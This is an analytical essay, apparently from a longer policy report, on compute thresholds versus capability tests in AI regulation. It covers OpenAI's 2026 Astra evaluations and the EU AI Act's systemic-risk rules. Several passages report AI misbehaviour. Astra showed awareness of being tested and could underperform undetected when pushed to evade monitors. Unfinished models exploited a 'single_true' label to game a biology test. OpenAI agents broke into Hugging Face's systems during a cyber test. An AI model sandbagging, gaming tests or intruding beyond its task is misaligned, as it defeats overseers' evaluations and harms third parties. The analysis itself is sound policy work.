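*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, also objects that thresholds give developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute. This must matter little to most developers, since compute is already expensive, but it matters more to those close to a threshold. Nvidia made a similar adjustment after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there. The government tightened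 the rules a year later.

### Supercomputers and "governance misspecification"

American export controls on supercomputers show what can happen to a computing threshold over a longer period. The controls were meant to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. The limit, set in 1991, was 195 million theoretical operations per second. It applied to a machine's speed rather than a total count of operations, but officials chose it for much the same reason as an AI threshold, as a measurable substitute for what the machine might help someone do.

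Commercial computers soon overtook the original limit. The government raised it to 1,500 million operations per second in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. In 2000 it raised the limit three more times, to 20,000, 28,000 and 85,000 million. The last limit was 436 times the original, so it had doubled about once a year. Whenever an increase came late, American companies could not freely export machines that foreign buyers could get elsewhere.

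Raising the limit stopped helping by the late 1990s, when people could link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone could then exceed the limit using machines that were each below it. The controls still stayed in force until 2006, when the government replaced them with ones based on a different measure of performance.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article that recounts this history, uses it as an example of a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The term "misspecification" comes from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI tried to train a system to win a boat-racing game, but rewarded it for points rather than its place in the race. The system learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished. According to the article, an imprecise proxy can still be worth having. A 55-mile-per-hour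 speed limit prohibits some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

The article predicts that a compute threshold will soon cover both too much and too little, because more developers can afford to cross it as computing gets cheaper, and models below it become more capable as methods improve. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

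Forecasts suggest that many models will cross the current thresholds. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP and knew of none above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before.

Officials who controlled supercomputer exports knew which way to move their limit, but an AI regulator faces a tradeoff. Raising a compute threshold to spare ordinary developers excludes more capable models, while lowering it to catch those models brings in many more developers. Distillation and heavy computation at the time of use pose a problem more like the one clusters posed for export controls, because they let people reach the same capability with models that are each well below the threshold.

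## Testing for dangerous capabilities directly

A law could avoid the problems of a compute threshold by instead covering any model that tests show to be dangerous. In 2023 this would have achieved little, because nobody knew of a general-purpose model with dangerous capabilities. Leading AI companies now test new models for such capabilities before release and use the results to decide which safeguards the models need. Their procedures are the closest thing yet to a working critical-capability definition, although the companies wrote them for their own use.

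### From a harm to a pass mark

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to take extra precautions. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues counted three published company policies based on such thresholds: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. DeepMind called its thresholds "critical capability levels". The policies dealt mainly with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomous action. By 2025, capability thresholds were the most common kind in company safety policies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

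OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its thresholds on severe harms, considering only those that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In biology, one such harm is a terrorist attack with a known pathogen. OpenAI then names the ability that would make the attack more likely. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A further level, "Critical", covers abilities that would create a new kind of threat, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

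Next come a test and a pass mark. OpenAI believes that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, so it uses four sets of questions about laboratory work, most of them about experiments that have gone wrong. On one set, 36 virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI put the pass mark at 31 per cent, roughly the score that the best fifth of them reached. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results for Astra, the model it released in September 2026:

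| Questions about | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

A model that refuses to answer may still be able to, so OpenAI also calculates the last column, which adjusts for refusals. Astra passed three of the four tests with this adjustment and two without it. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

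A company can make these choices for itself, but a legislature would have to write them down and defend them. The tests compare the model with experts answering questions, while the threshold concerns novices in a laboratory. It is also unclear how much help the model must give to meet the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

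The pass marks aren't decisive either, because OpenAI treats them as "indicative" and decides by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject. This is reasonable for a company's safety policy, but a developer who could be fined would want to know in advance what the judgment depends on.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" cyber level

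A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's concern is that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. Its 2025 framework required the company to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

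On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary". On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical, the first to receive that label. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

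Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench was weaker evidence than it looked. The benchmark tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and Astra had probably seen some of them in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

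The most direct evidence came from experiments in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a target but no advice. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. On its test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of experiments may have used different standards of "hardened", or given the model different amounts of time and software.

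A lawyer could therefore argue about whether Astra meets the first condition. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, somewhat to its own disadvantage. If the designation had carried heavy legal duties, a less cautious developer could have cited Irregular's results and the word "many" to argue that its model did not meet the condition.

The evidence improved between 7 August and 1 September, but the criterion did not have to change. OpenAI took its first precautions because it could not rule out that the model had the ability, and made the designation because it believed the model did. Legislators writing a statute would have to choose between these standards of proof. The first resembles the "could" in Anderljung and colleagues' definition and covers more models, including some that qualify only because their developers tested them badly. The second covers fewer models, and a developer might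 avoid it for a while by not testing thoroughly.

The episode also shows how quickly such rules can become outdated. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was under way on 18 August, after Astra had come close to that threshold.

### The software around the model

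A test score depends on both the model and the software used to run it. This software, often called a harness, may give the model tools, store its notes or control how much of its earlier work it can see. On the day Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks.

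ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous capabilities, but scores on a test that does could also depend on the harness. If a law had set a pass mark of 80 per cent without naming the harness, Astra would have scored above it with one harness and below it with another on the same day.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI's policy is to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better method. Tests can therefore show that a model has an ability, but not conclusively that it lacks one.

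A law could deal with this by fixing the test conditions, much as the ARC Prize Foundation does with its standard harness. The criterion would then be a certain score under those conditions. This is precise, but the criterion would again not fully match the law's purpose, because an attacker can use any software. The law could reduce this mismatch by requiring new tests when better software appears, as OpenAI's framework does in some cases. But a model that a developer had cleared two years earlier could then become a frontier model, and if the developer had published the parameters, it could no longer add safeguards to every copy.

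Poor test design can cause errors too. OpenAI retired one biology test after noticing that some unfinished versions of its model had worked out how many correct answers each question had from a label in the test's software containing the words "single_true".

### Measuring help to real people

Question sets are quick to run, but the rule is about what people can do with a model's help. The direct way to test this is to give some novices a model and others only the internet, then watch them work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind, in which 153 participants attempted tasks that together simulated the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the group with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

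Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial is poor evidence that the models were useless. If a model doubled novices' success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level.

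The trial also used models from mid-2025, and companies had released better ones by the time the results appeared. This will keep happening as long as trials take months. If a law required proof from such trials, regulators would usually be deciding about models that developers had already replaced. If the law allowed question sets instead, regulators would still be relying on a proxy, although one more closely related to the danger than compute is.

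Cyber abilities are easier to test because the model can perform nearly the same task in a test as in a real attack. If it breaks into an up-to-date browser in a laboratory, that demonstrates the ability without a trial with novices. A critical-capability definition is therefore more workable for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, even though biological weapons have been the standard example in the debate over frontier AI.

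### Models that notice the test

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how the model behaves outside the tests.

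Apollo was studying Astra's tendencies, but a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. In capability tests, the worry is that a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection in experiments that pushed it to evade the monitors. This doesn't show that Astra would choose to underperform unprompted in a real test, but it means that OpenAI's monitors might not detect it if it did.

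Sandbagging casts doubt only on low scores, because a model cannot fake an attack that works. Astra's successes against the browser and the operating system therefore remain good evidence. For suspicious failures, OpenAI's framework offers either better elicitation or a deliberately high estimate of what the model can do. The second option brings back the "cannot rule out" standard, which covers more models.

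### Who tests, and when

The developer usually chooses the tests, sets the pass marks and interprets the results. It also pays for any safeguards that follow, so it has reason to prefer a low score. Koessler and colleagues think setting thresholds in advance helps, because the company then finds it harder to persuade itself that a result is acceptable. This protection is limited if the company can also replace its tests. OpenAI had good reasons for retiring several of its tests, but a developer could also do this without a good reason.

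Outsiders do some of the testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tested Astra, as did Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. But outside testers depend on the access developers give them. Apollo had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 rather than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol because it could not see Sol's written reasoning.

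Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. This incident makes it hard to recommend that every small developer test its own models for hacking ability without first setting up a very secure place to do it.

Astra is the clearest example of the timing problem. On 6 August it presumably already had most of the abilities that alarmed OpenAI, but some work on it took place under weaker security than the company required a day later. A legal duty that began only with the test result would have come too late to cover that work.

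OpenAI has since moved more of its checks to earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes evaluations of models and safeguards from training to release, with a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage. A statute could require the same. The unprotected period would then last only from one check to the next, though more frequent checks would cost more.

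The other way around the problem is to assume that any new model could be dangerous. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI described planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. The precautions then apply on time, but they depend on what counts as a new model rather than on a test. A company can decide that informally, but a law would need a feature known in advance, and training compute is the obvious candidate.

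OpenAI has also proposed a measure that developers could follow throughout training. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. It would set common benchmarks partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^L

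Here L is the loss from the scaling laws. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better training methods reduce perplexity without more compute, so a perplexity threshold would account for much of the algorithmic progress that a compute threshold misses.

But it would lose some of the practical advantages of compute. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that different companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. Perplexity still measures general ability, so it has the same weakness as compute as a guide to any particular danger.

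### A division of labour between three thresholds

Koessler and colleagues don't think regulators have to choose between compute and capability. They give each kind of threshold a different job:

- A compute threshold is only a first filter, and should not decide whether a company may go ahead with something risky.
- A capability threshold is the main trigger for further safeguards, including urgent steps such as a pause.
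- A risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, would be the ideal basis for decisions, but estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for that.

For now, they would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Researchers would then trace how a model's capability could lead to harm, and look for the level of capability at which the risk became too high.

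Other industries have usable numerical limits on risk. American aviation authorities want the probability of failures that prevent safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year. Both industries have long records of how their equipment fails.

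An invented example shows how much harder this is for AI. Suppose a government will accept an added risk of one in 1,000 per year that a novice succeeds in a biological attack because of AI, and that 20 novices try each year. The added risk is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the increase in each person's chance of success:

20 × increase = 0.001, so increase = 0.00005

The capability threshold would be the point at which a model raised a novice's chance of success by one in 20,000. No laboratory trial could detect an increase that small. If 200 people tried each year instead of 20, the permitted increase would be ten times smaller, and nobody knows how many would try. Koessler and colleagues are therefore right to let risk estimates inform capability thresholds without determining them. They also complain that companies tend to consider whether an ability *could* lead to disaster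 but neglect how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict.

The scheme still needs a filter that covers the dangerous models, which a fixed compute threshold may not do for long.

### Writing capability into law

Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation argues for a legal definition based on capability in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026). She notes that in February 2025 xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She calls the burden on harmless models above the threshold a "compliance tax", and adds that a category with hundreds of members no longer identifies exceptional cases.

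She wants Congress to instruct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a "dynamic" definition in consultation with industry. The centre would base it on the capabilities relevant to the harms these laws address and update it regularly. An expert body could drop a test that no longer works much faster than a legislature could amend a statute. This is an advantage because OpenAI has had to replace its own tests quickly.

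Her proposal leaves most of the difficult choices to that body. She does not specify which tests would count, who would run them or how certain a result would have to be. She also wants to identify both "today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks", and these aims can conflict because a model that is no longer among the best can still be dangerous. The centre would have to decide which aim took priority.

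Transformer had given the main argument against abandoning compute thresholds two years earlier. If capability alone determined which models the law covered, somebody would have to test every new model. That could mean thousands of evaluations of models that obviously pose no serious danger, and large companies could afford them more easily than startups. Other simple filters, such as spending or the number of users, are less closely related to performance than compute is, and many are known only after release.

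This argument is strong against fully testing every model, but weaker against cheap screening. OpenAI already runs automated tests first and brings in experts when it needs more evidence. A law could do the same, requiring automated tests for models above a fairly low compute threshold and expensive tests only for models that scored well on the automated ones. Small developers would still face some costs, but far lower ones than Transformer warned of.

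Transformer was also writing at a time when models gave a would-be attacker little more help than a search engine, and it expressly set aside the question of what to do once smaller models acquire a dangerous ability. OpenAI says one such ability has now appeared, so that question needs an answer now for cyberattacks. Tests may be a better way to find the next model like Astra than a compute threshold chosen in 2023.

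Several objections to a capability definition concern money and time. Governments could pay for larger trials, give outside testers more access and build secure facilities for small developers. Staged testing would avoid much of the delay, and delay hardly matters for rules about release.

Proving that a model *lacks* an ability would still be difficult with more money. Better elicitation makes it less likely that an ability stays hidden, but legislators would still have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. How much help a model can give, and to how many people, before it is too much is also a political decision that testers can't make. Neither problem makes a capability definition unworkable, since legislators could name the tests and accept some mistakes, as they do with breath tests for drivers.

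A test of a model cannot trigger duties that begin before the model is trained. A statute could have used OpenAI's own Critical threshold to restrict Astra's release in September 2026, but Astra could not have been tested in time to require tighter security when training began.

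## European Union law: compute as evidence of capability

The EU's AI Act avoids this timing problem by making capability the legal criterion and accepting training compute as provisional evidence of it. A developer can come under the rules before it has a model to test, and can in principle be released from them by showing that the model isn't capable enough to meet the criterion.

The Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to the European Commission, its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties add to the documentation and copyright rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

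### The definition, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the classification rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. A general-purpose model has to meet one of two conditions, neither of which mentions a number of FLOP. Under Article 51(1)(a), it must have "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission must have decided, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

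Article 3(64), in the text published by the European Commission, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is a relative-capability definition, much like the UK government's, and it doesn't mention danger.

Article 3(65) addresses danger by defining systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The legislators explain their reasoning in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The European Commission's *Recital 111* states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The legislators thus assumed that the most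 capable models are the ones to worry about, and wrote the criterion accordingly.

The standard moves as models improve. In a Q&A, the European Commission links systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", and its 2025 guidelines confirm that the required level of capability is not fixed. It is less clear how close to the top a model has to be. Read strictly, "match or exceed" might cover only a handful of models. The Commission uses the softer phrase "amongst the most advanced models" but sets no margin comparable to the Frontier Model Forum's twelve months, so the developer of the world's fifteenth-best model can't tell from the Act whether the model qualifies.

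Compute appears only in Article 51(2). If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but the developer can rebut this presumption. The AI Act resembles the drink-driving law described earlier that bans driving while impaired and treats a high breath-test reading as evidence. Recital 111 likewise calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

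The Commission follows the same pattern in its lower threshold, the 10^23 FLOP test for general-purpose models. It thought a list of the necessary capabilities would be unworkable because these models vary so much. But it accepts that a model trained with less compute is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

### Which way the threshold should move

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and to add benchmarks and other indicators. It would do so through delegated acts, which change details of a law under powers granted in that law. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change.

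Better algorithms seem to be a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware a reason to raise it. But the criterion is relative to the most advanced models, so better algorithms matter less here than they would under a dangerous-capability rule. If everyone's methods become six times as efficient, models trained with 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP both improve. The first was still trained with a hundredth of the compute and is no closer to being among the most advanced. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold only if it helps developers with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

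The 10^25 FLOP threshold therefore goes out of date mainly because the largest training runs keep growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that, when methods are the same, a hundredfold difference in compute produces a gap about three-quarters as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the leading models used 10^27 FLOP, a model just above the EU threshold would usually be well behind them.

The case for raising the threshold already looks fairly strong, since Grok 3 exceeded ten times the EU figure in February 2025, but the EU kept the threshold at 10^25 when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. Raising it would fit the Act's criterion and spare developers whose models are no longer near the top. However, it would also remove the presumption from some models that are as useful to an attacker as when they were new, which is a risk the Act was meant to address.

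### What counts towards 10^25 FLOP

The threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. The European Commission tells developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Developers may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and research that led only to better methods.

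A developer that builds on the parameters of an existing model must also count the compute used to train them. This closes one of the gaps discussed earlier, because a developer can no longer stay below the threshold by enlarging a trained model and counting only the extra training.

Distillation gets easier treatment. The developer of the smaller model doesn't have to count the compute used to train the stronger one, only the compute used to generate the stronger model's outputs. Take the distilled model from the earlier examples, with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of its own training, and suppose it learned from a 500-billion-parameter model that uses about 10^12 FLOP to produce each token:

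| Text from the stronger model | Compute to generate it | Smaller model's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens, all used | 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 trillion tokens, best tenth used | 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The second developer crosses the threshold because it must also count the compute used to generate text it discarded. If the same text were publicly accessible, neither developer would have to count any of this compute. The Commission exempts publicly accessible text because nobody can reliably separate artificial text from the rest of the internet. Even so, two developers could train identical models and only one would have to notify the Commission.

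Someone other than the original developer may also modify a model. The Commission then asks whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it again uses compute as the indicator. The modifier usually becomes responsible for the new model if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, the cutoff is 10^25 FLOP. A modifier who can't find or estimate the original figure should use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new one has high-impact capabilities too.

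In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications used more than a third of the original model's compute, and called the one-third rule "primarily forward-looking". The rule does little about someone who fine-tunes an open model on virology papers with a hundredth of the original compute. It also seems to leave a gap around the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The resulting model has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the original developer stayed below the threshold and the second company added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still step in, because the one-third rule is only indicative.

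### A model above the threshold

Suppose a European company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Its estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will meet the requirement. Companies allocate compute in advance, according to the recital on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, so the two weeks can begin before training does. If this company settles its plans on 1 February, it has until 15 February to send its estimate and explain the calculation.

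A company that thinks its model will be mediocre can use Article 52(2) to argue, with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Read literally, this clause applies to developers who accept that their model has high-impact capabilities but deny that it presents systemic risks. The European Commission interprets it as also letting developers argue that their model lacks such capabilities, since systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities.

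The company has to supply the evidence. With no finished model at this stage, it would offer forecast benchmark results, perhaps extrapolated from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the design, the data, the training methods and any tools the model will use. It will then consider whether the company has presented arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, taking into account the forecasts and how far the model exceeds the threshold. This company, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, therefore has a better chance than one at 10^26.

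A developer whose model is among the best would have to use the literal version of the argument and show that the model poses no systemic risk anyway. The Commission won't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason, because it regards them as ways of managing a risk that is still there. The guidelines don't settle whether leaving all virology out of the training data would count as one of the model's "specific characteristics" or as another safeguard.

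Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft of its decision and let the company respond. A rejection confirms that the model is in the systemic-risk class and that the company's duties began when the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the class, but only from the day the company learns of the decision. Arguing therefore doesn't suspend any duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide. If the company later changes its plans substantially, it must notify the Commission again and may lose its exemption.

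This procedure handles early precautions well. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pretraining run, so duties such as cybersecurity can apply during training even if no one has tested the model. The procedure handles evidence less well, because the company must present its arguments with a notification that may come before training, when it has only forecasts. Research on forecasting benchmark scores has had uneven results. Test scores from the finished model would be much more convincing, but Article 52 gives a company whose first arguments failed no express right to submit those scores later.

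The Act also has no express procedure for removing such a model once better ones overtake it. The Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". If that is the only assessment, the relative standard determines which models enter the class but doesn't automatically remove them later. This would avoid the main weakness of relative definitions by keeping dangerous old models covered, but it would keep harmless ones covered too.

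### A model below the threshold

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP but uses unusually good data and a lot of reinforcement learning. The model matches the leading models on tests of programming and science, and two million people in the EU let it operate their browsers and email.

Under Article 51(1)(a), this model belongs in the systemic-risk class because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but the laboratory will probably not notify anyone. According to the European Commission, until a delegated act adds other triggers, a developer must notify only if it crosses 10^25 FLOP or makes a large enough modification to a model with high-impact capabilities. The laboratory has done neither. Without official benchmarks, developers also have no agreed way to find out whether a model meets the capability criterion.

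The Commission can then designate the model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. Recital 113, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes the alert system as an addition to monitoring by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Officials would apply the criteria in Annex XIII. The examples in Recital 111 include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and private users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This model would do well on several of them.

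If the Commission designates a laboratory's model on 1 March, the laboratory has to comply from the day it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment from 1 September, six months later, if it has objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since March. If the Commission keeps the designation, the laboratory can ask again after another six months. Article 52 doesn't expressly give this regular opportunity to a developer caught by the compute presumption.

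The distilled model that can help a novice make a biological weapon would be a more difficult case if its total stayed at 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose it is otherwise ordinary and few people use it. Its general capabilities would not be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission could argue that its *impact* is equivalent, since one attack could harm a great many people, but the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model lacks. The Commission would therefore need a generous reading of "equivalent" to cover the model under the AI Act, whereas the weapons test alone would be enough under a critical-capability definition.

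Recital 111 also allows for designation based on a model's reach, which is distinct from both how developers built the model and what it can do. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published an external study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), which does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Considering reach makes some sense because an unremarkable chatbot could cause harm if enough people used it, but reach would be a poor way to find a model that is dangerous in the hands of one person.

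### "Sufficient but not necessary"

A model doesn't have to exceed 10^25 FLOP to count as a systemic-risk model under EU law, because a model below the threshold can qualify by its capabilities or by designation. People often say that exceeding the threshold is sufficient, but that depends on which legal consequence is meant.

| Consequence for a general-purpose model | Is exceeding 10^25 FLOP enough? |
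|---|---|
| The law presumes high-impact capabilities | Yes |
| The developer must notify the Commission | Yes |
| The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments | Yes |
| The model stays in the class after the Commission has considered them | Only if the arguments fail |

Calling compute sufficient is accurate for the period before a decision, but not for the final classification. If compute alone settled the classification, a developer's evidence about capability would be irrelevant and Article 52(2) would have no purpose.

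Even if few developers rebut the presumption, it is not a definition, because the Commission must consider whether the model is among the most advanced when it assesses a rebuttal. It cannot reject a rebuttal merely because the model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, since every rebuttal concerns a model that exceeded that threshold.

### Whether rebuttal works in practice

The Commission has been able to accept or reject such arguments, and to designate models, since 2 August 2025. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs developers to a confidential online system for notifications and reassessment requests. No decision on a rebuttal or designation of a model below the threshold appears to be public.

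This silence is weak evidence, because developers are reluctant to publish details of unreleased models and the Commission has to protect developers' trade secrets. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the only sign of a successful rebuttal there would be the model's absence.

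The rules give developers good reasons not to argue that their model is well behind the leading ones. The developer carries the burden of proof, may have to rely on forecasts, must keep meeting its obligations while the Commission decides, and doesn't know how far behind is enough. It would also be somewhat embarrassing commercially for a company that advertises its model as state of the art to tell the Commission otherwise.

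For now, the presumption probably works much like a fixed rule for most developers above the threshold. It works exactly like one until the Commission decides on a rebuttal, because the duties still apply. A developer with a clearly outdated or failed model has a real chance of rebutting the presumption, but there is no public case from which to judge how good that chance is.

The presumption will become harder to defend if the threshold stays where it is. If only 20 of the 165 models that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects above the threshold by the end of 2028 counted as the most advanced, the presumption would be right for about 12 per cent of them. Article 52(2) treats a weak model above the threshold as an exception, but by then most models above it would be weak. The Commission could assess the many rebuttals one by one, but raising the threshold or adopting benchmarks would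 be simpler, and Article 51(3) already requires it to do so when necessary.

The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and it intends to revise them as it gains experience. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could decide, for instance, that a developer must be allowed to submit test results after training, which would make the right to rebut much more useful.

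## United States law: compute as the test itself

Under EU law, training compute is evidence of capability that a developer can try to rebut. In California, New York and Illinois, compute is the test itself, so a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model even if it turns out to be weak. That threshold comes from a federal executive order, which used it as a stopgap alongside a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

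### Executive Order 14110

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with a wide range of worries about AI, including fraud, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. A narrower part of the order required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that might endanger security or public health.

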